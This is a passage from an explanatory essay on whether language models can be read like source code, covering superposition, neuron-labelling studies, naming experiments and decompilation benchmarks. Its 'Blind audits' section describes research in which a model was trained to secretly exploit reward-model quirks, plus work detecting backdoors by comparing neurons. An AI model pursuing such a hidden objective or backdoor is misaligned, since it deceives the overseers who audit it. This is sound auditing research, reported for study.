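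Somebody who watched only the first of the two neurons would see 1 for French and −0.5 for both dogs and recipes. They would call that neuron polysemantic, and they could not tell dogs from recipes without looking at the second neuron.

### Untangling, and what it leaves tangled

If networks do store features as directions, researchers first have to find those directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to approximate the first network's neuron values as a sum of a few features from a very long list. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but researchers who use them are studying an approximation of the model.

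Even a perfect list of features would not let anyone read the network as a program. Turner, Wu and Batson explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). A line of code does the same operation every time it runs, and its counterpart in a network is a weight, which connects the same two units on every input. One would therefore look to the weights for a description that holds in all contexts. But when features overlap, some of the calculated links between them are of no use to the network. In the example above, the link between "French" and "dog" is −0.5 only because three directions have been fitted into a plane, but someone who calculated it might conclude that the network treats French as evidence against dogs.

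Turner and colleagues call these links interference weights, and define them as links that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse. Some are large. Researchers had earlier found many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a model with a single layer and scored each link by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. Programs also contain useless parts, such as lines that no input can reach, but a programmer can often recognise these from the text. Separating the useful weights in a network from the by-products is a research problem even when the model is tiny.

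### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI and now at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented the standard examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition, including the famous cat-and-car neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata said the field had misread that neuron. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons were mostly legible all along, but that bad tools and some fixable design problems hid this.

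The Chinese technology site Leiphone describes a new analysis of 4e:55, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers used to have a program adjust an image until the neuron's output was as high as possible. But InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the adjusted images whether or not the neuron responded to animals. Cammarata's team made the program stay close to the way real pictures activate the network. They also looked for what pushed the neuron's output furthest in the negative direction. This evidence suggests that 4e:55 detects V shapes. A fox's narrow face, a jet of flame and the pointed front of a car all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push its output in the negative direction.

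The second classic example was a group of dog neurons that also received a signal about cars. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and interpreted it as superposition, because the network seemed to be storing "car" among unrelated neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now reports that no later layer uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect whether an object directly faces the camera and has matching sides, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

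Losing two examples does not refute superposition, but it matters because those examples had persuaded people of it. The essay's broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, a network in which researchers had thought only about 5 per cent of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata kept the network's size and training pictures the same but added design improvements that others have introduced since 2014 to help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100 per cent of the retrained network's last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

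In the most extreme test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable, even though superposition should appear when a network runs out of neurons, making each one respond to a mix of unrelated features. One neuron, for example, detected curves and rings that ten separate detectors used to handle.

This is a real test of the theory, but perhaps an easy one, because the layer detects curves and almost every photograph contains them. As the two-neuron arithmetic shows, overlapping directions help only when features seldom occur together, so someone who accepts superposition need not expect much of it in this layer. A layer that stores thousands of rare facts would be a harder test. When Cammarata retrains the original InceptionV1 design, the deep layers are also still messy. How easy a network is to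 read can evidently depend on how engineers built it, as with codebases.

Cammarata has his own explanation, recursive generalisation, for neurons that still seem to do several things. He compares it to a branch that keeps sprouting smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watches the neuron develop can follow every step, but someone who sees only the finished neuron will think it arbitrary, much as a kernel developer may be puzzled by a line whose history is lost.

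For language models, the essay reports what it calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure.

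Those two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models, tools and standards of success. The 90 per cent also depends on how weak a response one counts, and on whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata raises these problems himself, and says he included a score mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

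Judging whether a neuron makes sense is also difficult because people are good at finding connections. A motivated reader shown a fox, a flame and a fireboat's spray will find something that unites them, and the more abstract the label, the easier this gets. Sometimes the connection is real. One tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, but the neuron often detects that the word "boat" comes next. The tool missed this because it only looked at the preceding text. Still, a label deserves trust only if it can predict what the neuron will do on text that wasn't used to choose the label.

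### The replies

The 26,000-word essay drew strong reactions well beyond the field. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Others were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field.

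Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be correct, because they describe different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a function that can be named, while Hilton refers to how much of a model's workings anyone understands. Someone could label every component on a circuit board as a resistor, a capacitor or a chip without having any idea what the device does. Cammarata has accepted that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

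### Testing the labels

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, reports measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This language model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

They first asked how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' outputs to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, this would lower the probability it typically gives to the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. This drop is small, so somebody explaining a prediction can leave out most neurons. However, the loss is an average, so it will hardly change if the missing outputs matter only for some rare behaviour, which is often what an inspector is looking for.

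Next they traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one role that far outweighed the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

The third set of tests deals directly with the worry about common threads. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Tigges and colleagues then checked what somebody could do with only the description:

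- A second model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- A simulation of the neuron, based on the description, replaced the real one. It undid 73 per cent of the damage that switching the neuron off causes, measured against the most that any replacement could undo, and only where the neuron fires strongly.
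- A model wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because the description had to work on text that did not exist before. The first test is less demanding than it sounds, because random passages rarely mention Colorado, so a description that mentions it will do well against them even if it leaves out the tornadoes. The 73 per cent result falls in between, and shows that the descriptions capture most of what a neuron does when it fires strongly but lose something. Over hundreds of thousands of neurons, such losses might cancel out or build up, and tests on single neurons cannot show which.

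*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons give as compact a description of its calculations as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If so, researchers gain little compactness by training a second network to stand in for the first.

### A smaller share of a larger number

All the measurements of sparsity in Goodfire's paper come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the exercise on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Four of the families in the study use all their neurons for every token:

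| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In each of these families, the share of neurons a model needs falls as the model grows. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons rises 36-fold, so the number needed still goes up. Both sides can therefore cite this study. The share is relevant to whether networks are orderly, while the number is relevant to anyone who has to explain a particular answer.

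At one minute per neuron, using the first section's measure of reading time, reading the 286,000 neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 2.4 working years, and an answer usually has hundreds of tokens. A processor running ordinary code also carries out an enormous number of steps, but a person only has to read a three-line loop once, even if it runs a million times.

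Labelling every neuron once looks more feasible. If 286,000 neurons are 21.5 per cent of the total, the model has about 1.33 million, and labelling them at a minute each would take 11 working years, about a tenth of the time needed to read the Linux kernel. AI agents can do this labelling. But the neurons can affect one another in too many ways to check like this, since they form nearly 900 billion pairs.

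inneratom-ai also questions how much of the neatness comes from the neurons themselves. In models with experts, a component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives. Neurons in two such models looked very selective, but they looked almost as selective when the researchers replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard sorting method, so much of the order came from the grouping. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Goodfire's count also left out one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them, rather than 7.8 per cent, to stay within the 2.9 per cent limit.

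### Where superposition may remain

Besides neurons, a language model has a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds its results to. The list is thousands of numbers long, while the neurons that write to it can number more than a million across all layers.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models compress features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. If the neurons overlapped as well, the interference would add up to too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more capacity than the overlap saved. A Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into parts that work separately also found fewer live parts than neurons, which would be surprising if each neuron did several unrelated jobs. These arguments support the view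 but don't prove it, and Linsefors applies them only to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity.

If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's claim about neurons and the older worry about tangled networks are compatible. Each neuron would be understandable on its own, but neurons communicate through a channel in which features overlap, and the connections between them would still include the interference that Turner and colleagues describe. A reader would have a good account of what each neuron does but an unreliable account of how they connect. Those connections matter a great deal for finding errors, since a flaw like the one in OpenBSD lies in how several simple steps combine.

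### Naming a neuron and predicting a model

A neuron's label also depends on whether researchers look at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that becomes active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts. In both cases, however, it makes the model more likely to produce "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not include the name. In Shone and Dunlap's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that when a fact depends on many neurons, most of them represent something related to the fact, so distributed knowledge can still be readable.

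Even a correct label might not help much in predicting what the model will do. testingthewaters accepts much of Goodfire's evidence but objects that familiar cases are the easy ones to explain. Researchers hoped interpretability would reveal harmful behaviour before it appears. A simple test would be whether we learn more from the explanation than from reading the prompt. If the prompt mentions Colorado, a report that the Colorado neuron is active adds nothing. testingthewaters wants the methods tried on less ordinary material, including gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

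Source code can let a reader predict how a program will handle unusual input. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, used OpenBSD's code to predict that a message unlike any in ordinary traffic would cause a crash. Goodfire has taken a step toward this with trained networks by writing text that activates a chosen neuron, but this predicts only that neuron's output, not the model's answer.

There is also evidence that labels can mislead outside the conditions in which researchers assigned them. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal values to push its behaviour in some direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which he applied it. This contradicts the common assumption that a direction stands for one concept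 and that a larger amount means more of it. He also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated third. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but because he trained the vectors to produce it, they don't show how common it is, which an inspector who relies on labelled directions would want to know.

### Blind audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment on a language model that parallels the code-review experiments. Many developers train language models using a second model, called a reward model, to score their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained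 it to exploit some of these quirks. This gave the model a hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. It also exploited quirks that it had learned about only from the documents and had never been trained to exploit.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they questioned the model, searched the data and examined the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

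Three of the four teams succeeded, a higher rate than reviewers achieved in most of the experiments on code. But this was one model with one planted objective, and whole teams worked on it. The successful teams could also search documents that described the quirks the model exploited. Because they had both the data and the weights, it is unclear how much reading the network helped them. The result does suggest that access matters, since the unsuccessful team had the kind of access that ordinary customers of an AI company have.

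More recent work relies more on the network itself. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in models given harmful extra training with the same neuron in the original version. Some of the models had a backdoor, which is bad behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Others had become generally harmful after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from data that did not openly contain it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The paper also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples.

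Researchers can compare two versions of a model, much as programmers normally review a change to code rather than the whole codebase. This makes the task much smaller, but it works only for someone who has both versions and reason to trust the older one. If the older version already had the unwanted behaviour, the comparison may not reveal it.

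## Whether the network or the task makes a model hard to read

A delivery app that adds a tip to a bill is easier to understand than a language model that answers questions about chess, medicine and the Gospels, but the app also does far less. Perhaps any system that could do the language model's job would be just as hard to read. Researchers can test this by comparing different kinds of system on the same task, or by comparing systems of the same kind on different tasks. There is some evidence from both types of comparison.

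### Names that the mathematics ignores

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that names account for much of the apparent difference in interpretability. His example is a textbook causal model with five variables. The season affects the chance of rain and the chance that people run a sprinkler. Either can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery.

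A computer stores such a model as tables of probabilities. It gets the probability of any combination of events by multiplying entries from the tables, where the bar means "given":

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Replacing the five names with the letters A to E changes none of the model's answers. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well a person sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's work. A reader who sees only the letters cannot tell which of the two subjects the model is about.

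Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and he doesn't count a part's name as evidence of such a connection. To check that a variable called "tree" tracks trees, a researcher would have to test it the same way as an unnamed neuron. Wentworth suggests we may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, since nobody assumes they know what an unnamed neuron means.

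Names in ordinary code can mislead too. In the check that fixes Heartbleed, the variable "payload" holds the length that the sender claims for the text, which may be thousands of times the actual length.

### Code without names

If names were most of what makes code readable, people would struggle to understand code without them. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional programmers to find defects in 15-line pieces of code. The programmers were 19 per cent faster when variable names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to find a defect in three attempts, so this figure doesn't measure how often bad names stop readers from finding a defect at all.

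Names made a larger difference when the task was to say what the code was for. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson showed nine professionals six functions from popular Java libraries, with the function's own name hidden. Some participants saw the original variable names, while others started with single letters and saw the names later, in stages. Participants who had the names took 2.5 to 8 minutes to explain one function, which reverses part of a list, and those who started with letters took 7 to 19. None of the second group got it right until they saw the names of the function's inputs. They had all overlooked a "−1" that leaves out the last item, and noticed what it did only when they learned that one input was called "endIndexExclusive".

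For two of the six functions, however, the original names made the code harder to understand. One variable held a number, but its name suggested text. Among participants who saw that name, one gave up after 21 minutes and another answered wrong, while everyone who started with letters got it right. The groups were tiny, but Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen these functions for their bad names, which suggests that such names are fairly common.

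Language models show a similar pattern. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in working programs and asked models to summarise them. On ordinary code, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 with the names replaced. It recognised a Minesweeper game with the original names, but without them it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. On solutions to programming puzzles, where the purpose is clear from the method, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

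Memory also explained some of what looked like reading. When Le and colleagues gave the puzzle programs new inputs and asked GPT-4o for the output, it gave the answer for the old input in 13 cases. With altered names, this happened five times or fewer.

Misleading names in code can confuse a model more than meaningless ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, had models choose which of two descriptions fitted a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, chose correctly 99 per cent of the time with the original names and equally often with placeholders such as "var0", but only 76 per cent of the time when the names came from the program in the other description. Changing a variable's name made little difference in a separate test, where the models had to say what type of data the variable held and the nearby code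 contained enough information to work it out.

Readers, then, use names mostly to learn what a program is for, and can still work out what it does from the rest of the text. If someone renamed every variable in OpenSSL's heartbeat routine, it would still copy a number of bytes without first comparing that number with anything. But the code in these experiments kept the names of standard library functions and the programming language's own words, such as "if" and "return", which are more informative than any part of a weights file.

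### How many parts have no name

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title went too far. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers to solve a problem and a model like the sprinkler one needs 5, the smaller model is plainly easier to interpret. If the network needs a quadrillion and the other model a trillion, nobody can interpret either. The network is 1,000 times larger in both cases, so the ratio matters less than whether the smaller model is small enough for anyone to interpret. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that systems based on logic or probability can be giant inscrutable messes too.

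Other commenters objected that deep learning models are hard to read because they are learned. An engineer could build a small, readable network by hand, choosing the meaning of each neuron and setting the weights to match. An algorithm could also produce a sprinkler-style model with a billion variables, and nobody would have time to name them. On this view, code is easier to read because somebody designed it piece by piece, and names are a by-product of that work.

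One commenter thought that even an unlabelled probability model has an advantage over a neural network, because its user knows from the start what procedure combines its tables into an answer. Researchers would regard it as a great advance to discover that a neural network was running the same procedure on tables of its own, even though they would still have to interpret the tables.

### Difficulty from the subject matter

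In 2023, some people on AI forums argued that models are hard to read because of their subject matter rather than because they are neural networks. People write about a vast range of real and imagined things, so a system that predicts their writing well must represent many of them, and its workings will be complicated whatever it is made of. Researchers have fully worked out some small networks trained on simple problems, which suggests that weights are not inherently impossible to understand. The known alternatives to these networks also look harder to inspect. Brain cells, for example, fire at irregular times, and nobody can copy the strengths of their connections into a file.

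Karpathy's name generator gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty comes from the task. A programmer who wanted a readable version could make a table of how often each of the 27 symbols follows any given symbol. Each of its 27 × 27 = 729 entries would have a plain meaning, such as how often "m" follows "e". But this table uses only the previous symbol. Using the previous two takes 27³ = 19,683 entries, and using three takes 531,441. Karpathy's network can use all the preceding letters of a name with only 4,192 weights. It needs so few because each weight helps with many different predictions, which is also why no weight has a meaning as simple as a table entry's.

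Both methods deal with the same subject, so the subject can't explain why the entries are readable and the weights are not. It does help explain why people use networks anyway, since the readable method becomes impossibly large long before it can handle a sentence.

An interpretability researcher in the 2023 debate accepted that easier alternatives probably don't exist, but argued that neural networks are also hard to read for reasons of their own, including superposition, muddled representations, and patterns that seem meaningful but turn out to be illusions.

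Another participant thought the argument undermined itself, because if interpretability can succeed, every network has a readable equivalent that engineers could in principle write directly. The reply was that an equivalent may exist without anyone being able to find it before training the network. Many networks, for example, can be converted exactly into decision trees, which are long series of yes-or-no questions. But the tree may be enormous, and a method that searches for trees directly might never find it.

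### The same task in an easier network

The best test is to train two networks on the same text until they predict it equally well, and see whether one is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. In one kind, the training program set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest, so each neuron received input from few others. The researchers looked for circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a particular small task. The circuits in these sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

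The subject matter cannot account for that difference, because both networks had learned to predict the same text equally well. Cammarata's results from retraining InceptionV1 with a newer design suggest the same. Sparse networks may also be readable down to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain many of the remaining weights individually, across all the training text and not just in one task, which they could not do with ordinary networks.

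*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes its networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still hard to keep such networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while commercial models have hundreds of billions. So the way a network is built clearly affects how hard it is to read, but it is still possible that any network able to do what the best models do would be very hard to read.

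### A ChatGPT written by hand

A thought experiment from the same 2023 debate describes the other extreme, in which a huge team of skilled programmers writes a version of ChatGPT in neat, well-commented Python. The program runs a chess engine when asked to play chess, uses an algebra package for algebra, and has code for poetry that counts syllables and checks rhymes. It also contains a giant list of facts, including "Penguins live in Antarctica".

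Now somebody changes that line to say that penguins live in Canada. Penguins then appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The program, when asked what native Canadians traditionally ate, answers that they probably ate penguin but adds that it has no documented examples.

If this program's list had a billion facts, one to a line, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 working years to finish it. But someone asking about penguins could search for the word and find the line in seconds. A network has no such line, because one fact usually depends on many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found. A system can therefore be far too large to read in full and still be legible, if each thing is in one place and the reader can find it.

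The thought experiment assumes the hardest part is already done. For one edit to affect both the poems and the answer about food, every part of the program has to look up the fact and work out what follows from it. Somebody would have to write a general procedure for that, and neural networks took only a few years to overtake decades of attempts to program such abilities by hand.

People have written large, useful models of the world by hand. Commenters on Wentworth's post mention the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These programs are readable, although no one person understands the whole of any of them. But they deal with motion, light and contagion, for which scientists have strong theories, and Weizenbaum made an exception for programs of this kind. A language model also has to encode that tyres are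 usually black, that some people frown on wearing white after Labor Day, and when a particular inequality is worth trying in a proof. No theory covers all of that, so a handwritten version might turn into an endless list of special cases.

### Weights as a compiled binary

Source code may be the wrong thing to compare with a network. Chris Olah compared a network's weights to a binary in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) and extended the comparison in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

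| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Design document | Training objective |
| Source code | Nothing |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Values of the neurons for the current input |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A processor can run any program, and the binary determines which one. Similarly, an architecture can do many different jobs, depending on its weights. The binary and the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while memory contents and neuron values change.

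The last row matters most to Olah. An instruction like y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one unit affects another, so a reader has to understand both units before they can understand the weight. Weights can then look quite sensible. In InceptionV1, for instance, a car detector responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah treats researchers' illustrations of a neuron as suggestive variable names, and the weights as the actual code.

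The two sides differ in the second row. Programmers turn a design into source code and then compile it, whereas training turns an objective directly into weights. As Olah says, "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

Weights are harder to read than a binary for at least two reasons besides the lack of an original. First, each machine instruction has a fixed, documented meaning, such as "compare these two numbers" or "jump to this address", whereas most weights just multiply, so a reader can only learn what a weight does from what it connects. Second, a byte of memory usually holds one thing at a time, because processors are built to handle whole bytes. Olah thinks the design of networks also pushes features towards single neurons, but more weakly. The dispute over Cammarata's essay is about how often features end up in single neurons.

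### How well people and machines read binaries

Engineers often have to understand programs without the source code, particularly when they study malicious software. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a compiler discards names and data structures, and may rearrange the logic to make the program faster. Different source programs can produce the same binary, so no tool can be sure of recovering the original. A decompiler aims to produce a readable program that behaves the same way. It translates the machine instructions into a simpler common form, traces how data and control move through them, guesses the types of the variables, and writes out code that resembles C. Language models can then tidy the code and suggest names, though they sometimes change what the program does.

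Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested how well AI agents reverse-engineer compiled programs. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled the programs into 262 binaries and set six tasks for each, such as decoding files in an unknown format or writing a working client for an encrypted network protocol. The agents had standard tools, including decompilers, and could run the programs.

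OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for 149 of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result. It often refused the others on safety grounds. In a separate test without those safeguards, it fully succeeded on 88 per cent of first attempts. Other models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, fully solved 31.5 per cent of its graded binaries.

Compilers can leave function names in a binary or strip them out, and the experiment also tested how much this matters. Without names, the four weakest models scored 50 to 71 per cent lower and three stronger ones scored 10 to 15 per cent lower. GPT-6 Astra scored about 5.4 out of 6 either way. For programs, this goes against Wentworth's argument. Weak readers depend on names, but a good enough reader can get the information from the structure.

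The same experiment supports the view that the task matters. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every version of a file compressor of about 1,100 lines, at a cost of $0.90 per version. For a compressor of realistic size, it did not fully solve one version in eight, and the cost rose 35-fold to $31.45 per version. Both programs were binaries that compressed files, so the difference came from how much there was to understand.

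A binary can also be made hard to read on purpose. Spence and colleagues protected some of their binaries with encryption, misleading text and tricks that interfere with analysis tools. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, scored 5.33 out of 6 on unprotected binaries but only 0.32 on comparable protected ones. Each program had a readable original, and its instructions kept their documented meanings, but this was not enough for most models. Those models had relied on the binary being reasonably tidy, which a programmer and a compiler normally ensure and training does not. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, although each point cost one and a half times as much as on the unprotected binaries.

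Interpretability researchers have done something similar to working out an unknown file format, but on a much smaller scale. Olah describes how his colleagues understood the curve detectors, a small part of the 2014 image network InceptionV1, well enough to write a replacement from scratch. In 2023 he suspected that any interesting network would be harder to work out than the Linux kernel would be for someone who started from the binary. The programs in the 2026 experiment are about two thousand times smaller than the kernel, so even GPT-6 Astra's results do not show that AI can read a binary as large as the kernel's.

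## What counts as an error when nobody wrote down the behaviour

An error is a departure from a standard, so finding one requires a standard as well as a way to read the system. Spence and colleagues could grade their AI agents because each task had a right answer. A program that is supposed to decode a file either decodes it or doesn't. Someone inspecting a language model often has no right answer to compare its output with, for example when the model has advised a user to stay in an unpleasant job.

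### The rule that Heartbleed broke

Heartbleed broke a written rule. The rules for heartbeat messages are in RFC 6520, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012). If the stated length of the text is too large, "the received HeartbeatMessage MUST be discarded silently". By convention, MUST in such documents marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks one that a programmer may set aside for a good reason.

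Section 4 of RFC 6520 defines "too large" exactly. The message must have room for the stated text and at least 16 bytes of padding, and OpenSSL was missing the comparison that would have checked this. The OpenSSL developer Stephen Henson committed the repair with the comment "silently discard per RFC 6520 sec. 4" on the new line. Nobody could reasonably argue that the old behaviour was intended.

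Karpathy's name generator has no written specification. One of the names it made up was "vialan". Someone who dislikes that name can't show that it is a mistake, because neither the training file nor the loss contains a rule about what makes a good invented name. Much of a large language model's behaviour also has no specification. Its developers supply examples and scores, and what it does in other cases depends on what it happened to learn from them.

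### Many models with the same score

Researchers call this problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define a training procedure as underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on a held-out test. Such a test uses examples drawn in the same way as the training examples but not used in training. If the models behave differently on other kinds of input, some arbitrary detail, such as the random weights at the start of training, determines which behaviour users get.

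Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with only two adjustable numbers. The transmission rate, β, is how many people an infected person infects per day while almost everyone can still catch the disease. The duration, *D*, is how many days an infected person stays infectious on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, so data from the first weeks can reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. Two very different diseases can therefore look the same:

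| | Slow disease | Fast disease |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Days infectious, *D* | 20 | 2 |
| Early growth per day, β − 1/*D* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 30% | 1.5% |

In both cases the number of infected people doubles about once a week at first. The last row follows from the model's equations, which give a peak of 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β*D*. A forecaster who fits the model to early data could get either column, depending on where the fitting procedure started.

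The forecaster can fully understand this model by reading it, but still can't tell which column is right. Reading it does show that the forecaster needs to look up how long patients stay infectious, which doctors can measure. The weights of a neural network rarely correspond to anything a person could measure.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real networks. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On held-out photographs, the copies were right 75.9 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on normal photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. But when the researchers changed the photographs' brightness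 instead of pixelating them, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

A pixelated dog is still a dog, so the wrong answers in that experiment were clearly wrong. An experiment with BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was less clear-cut. The researchers trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, and all of them did about equally well. They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions, the answers followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. D'Amour and colleagues regard this correlation as reliance on a stereotype, but somebody else might want a model to reflect the labour market. Neither the training data nor the test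 established which view is right.

### From insecure code to robbing banks

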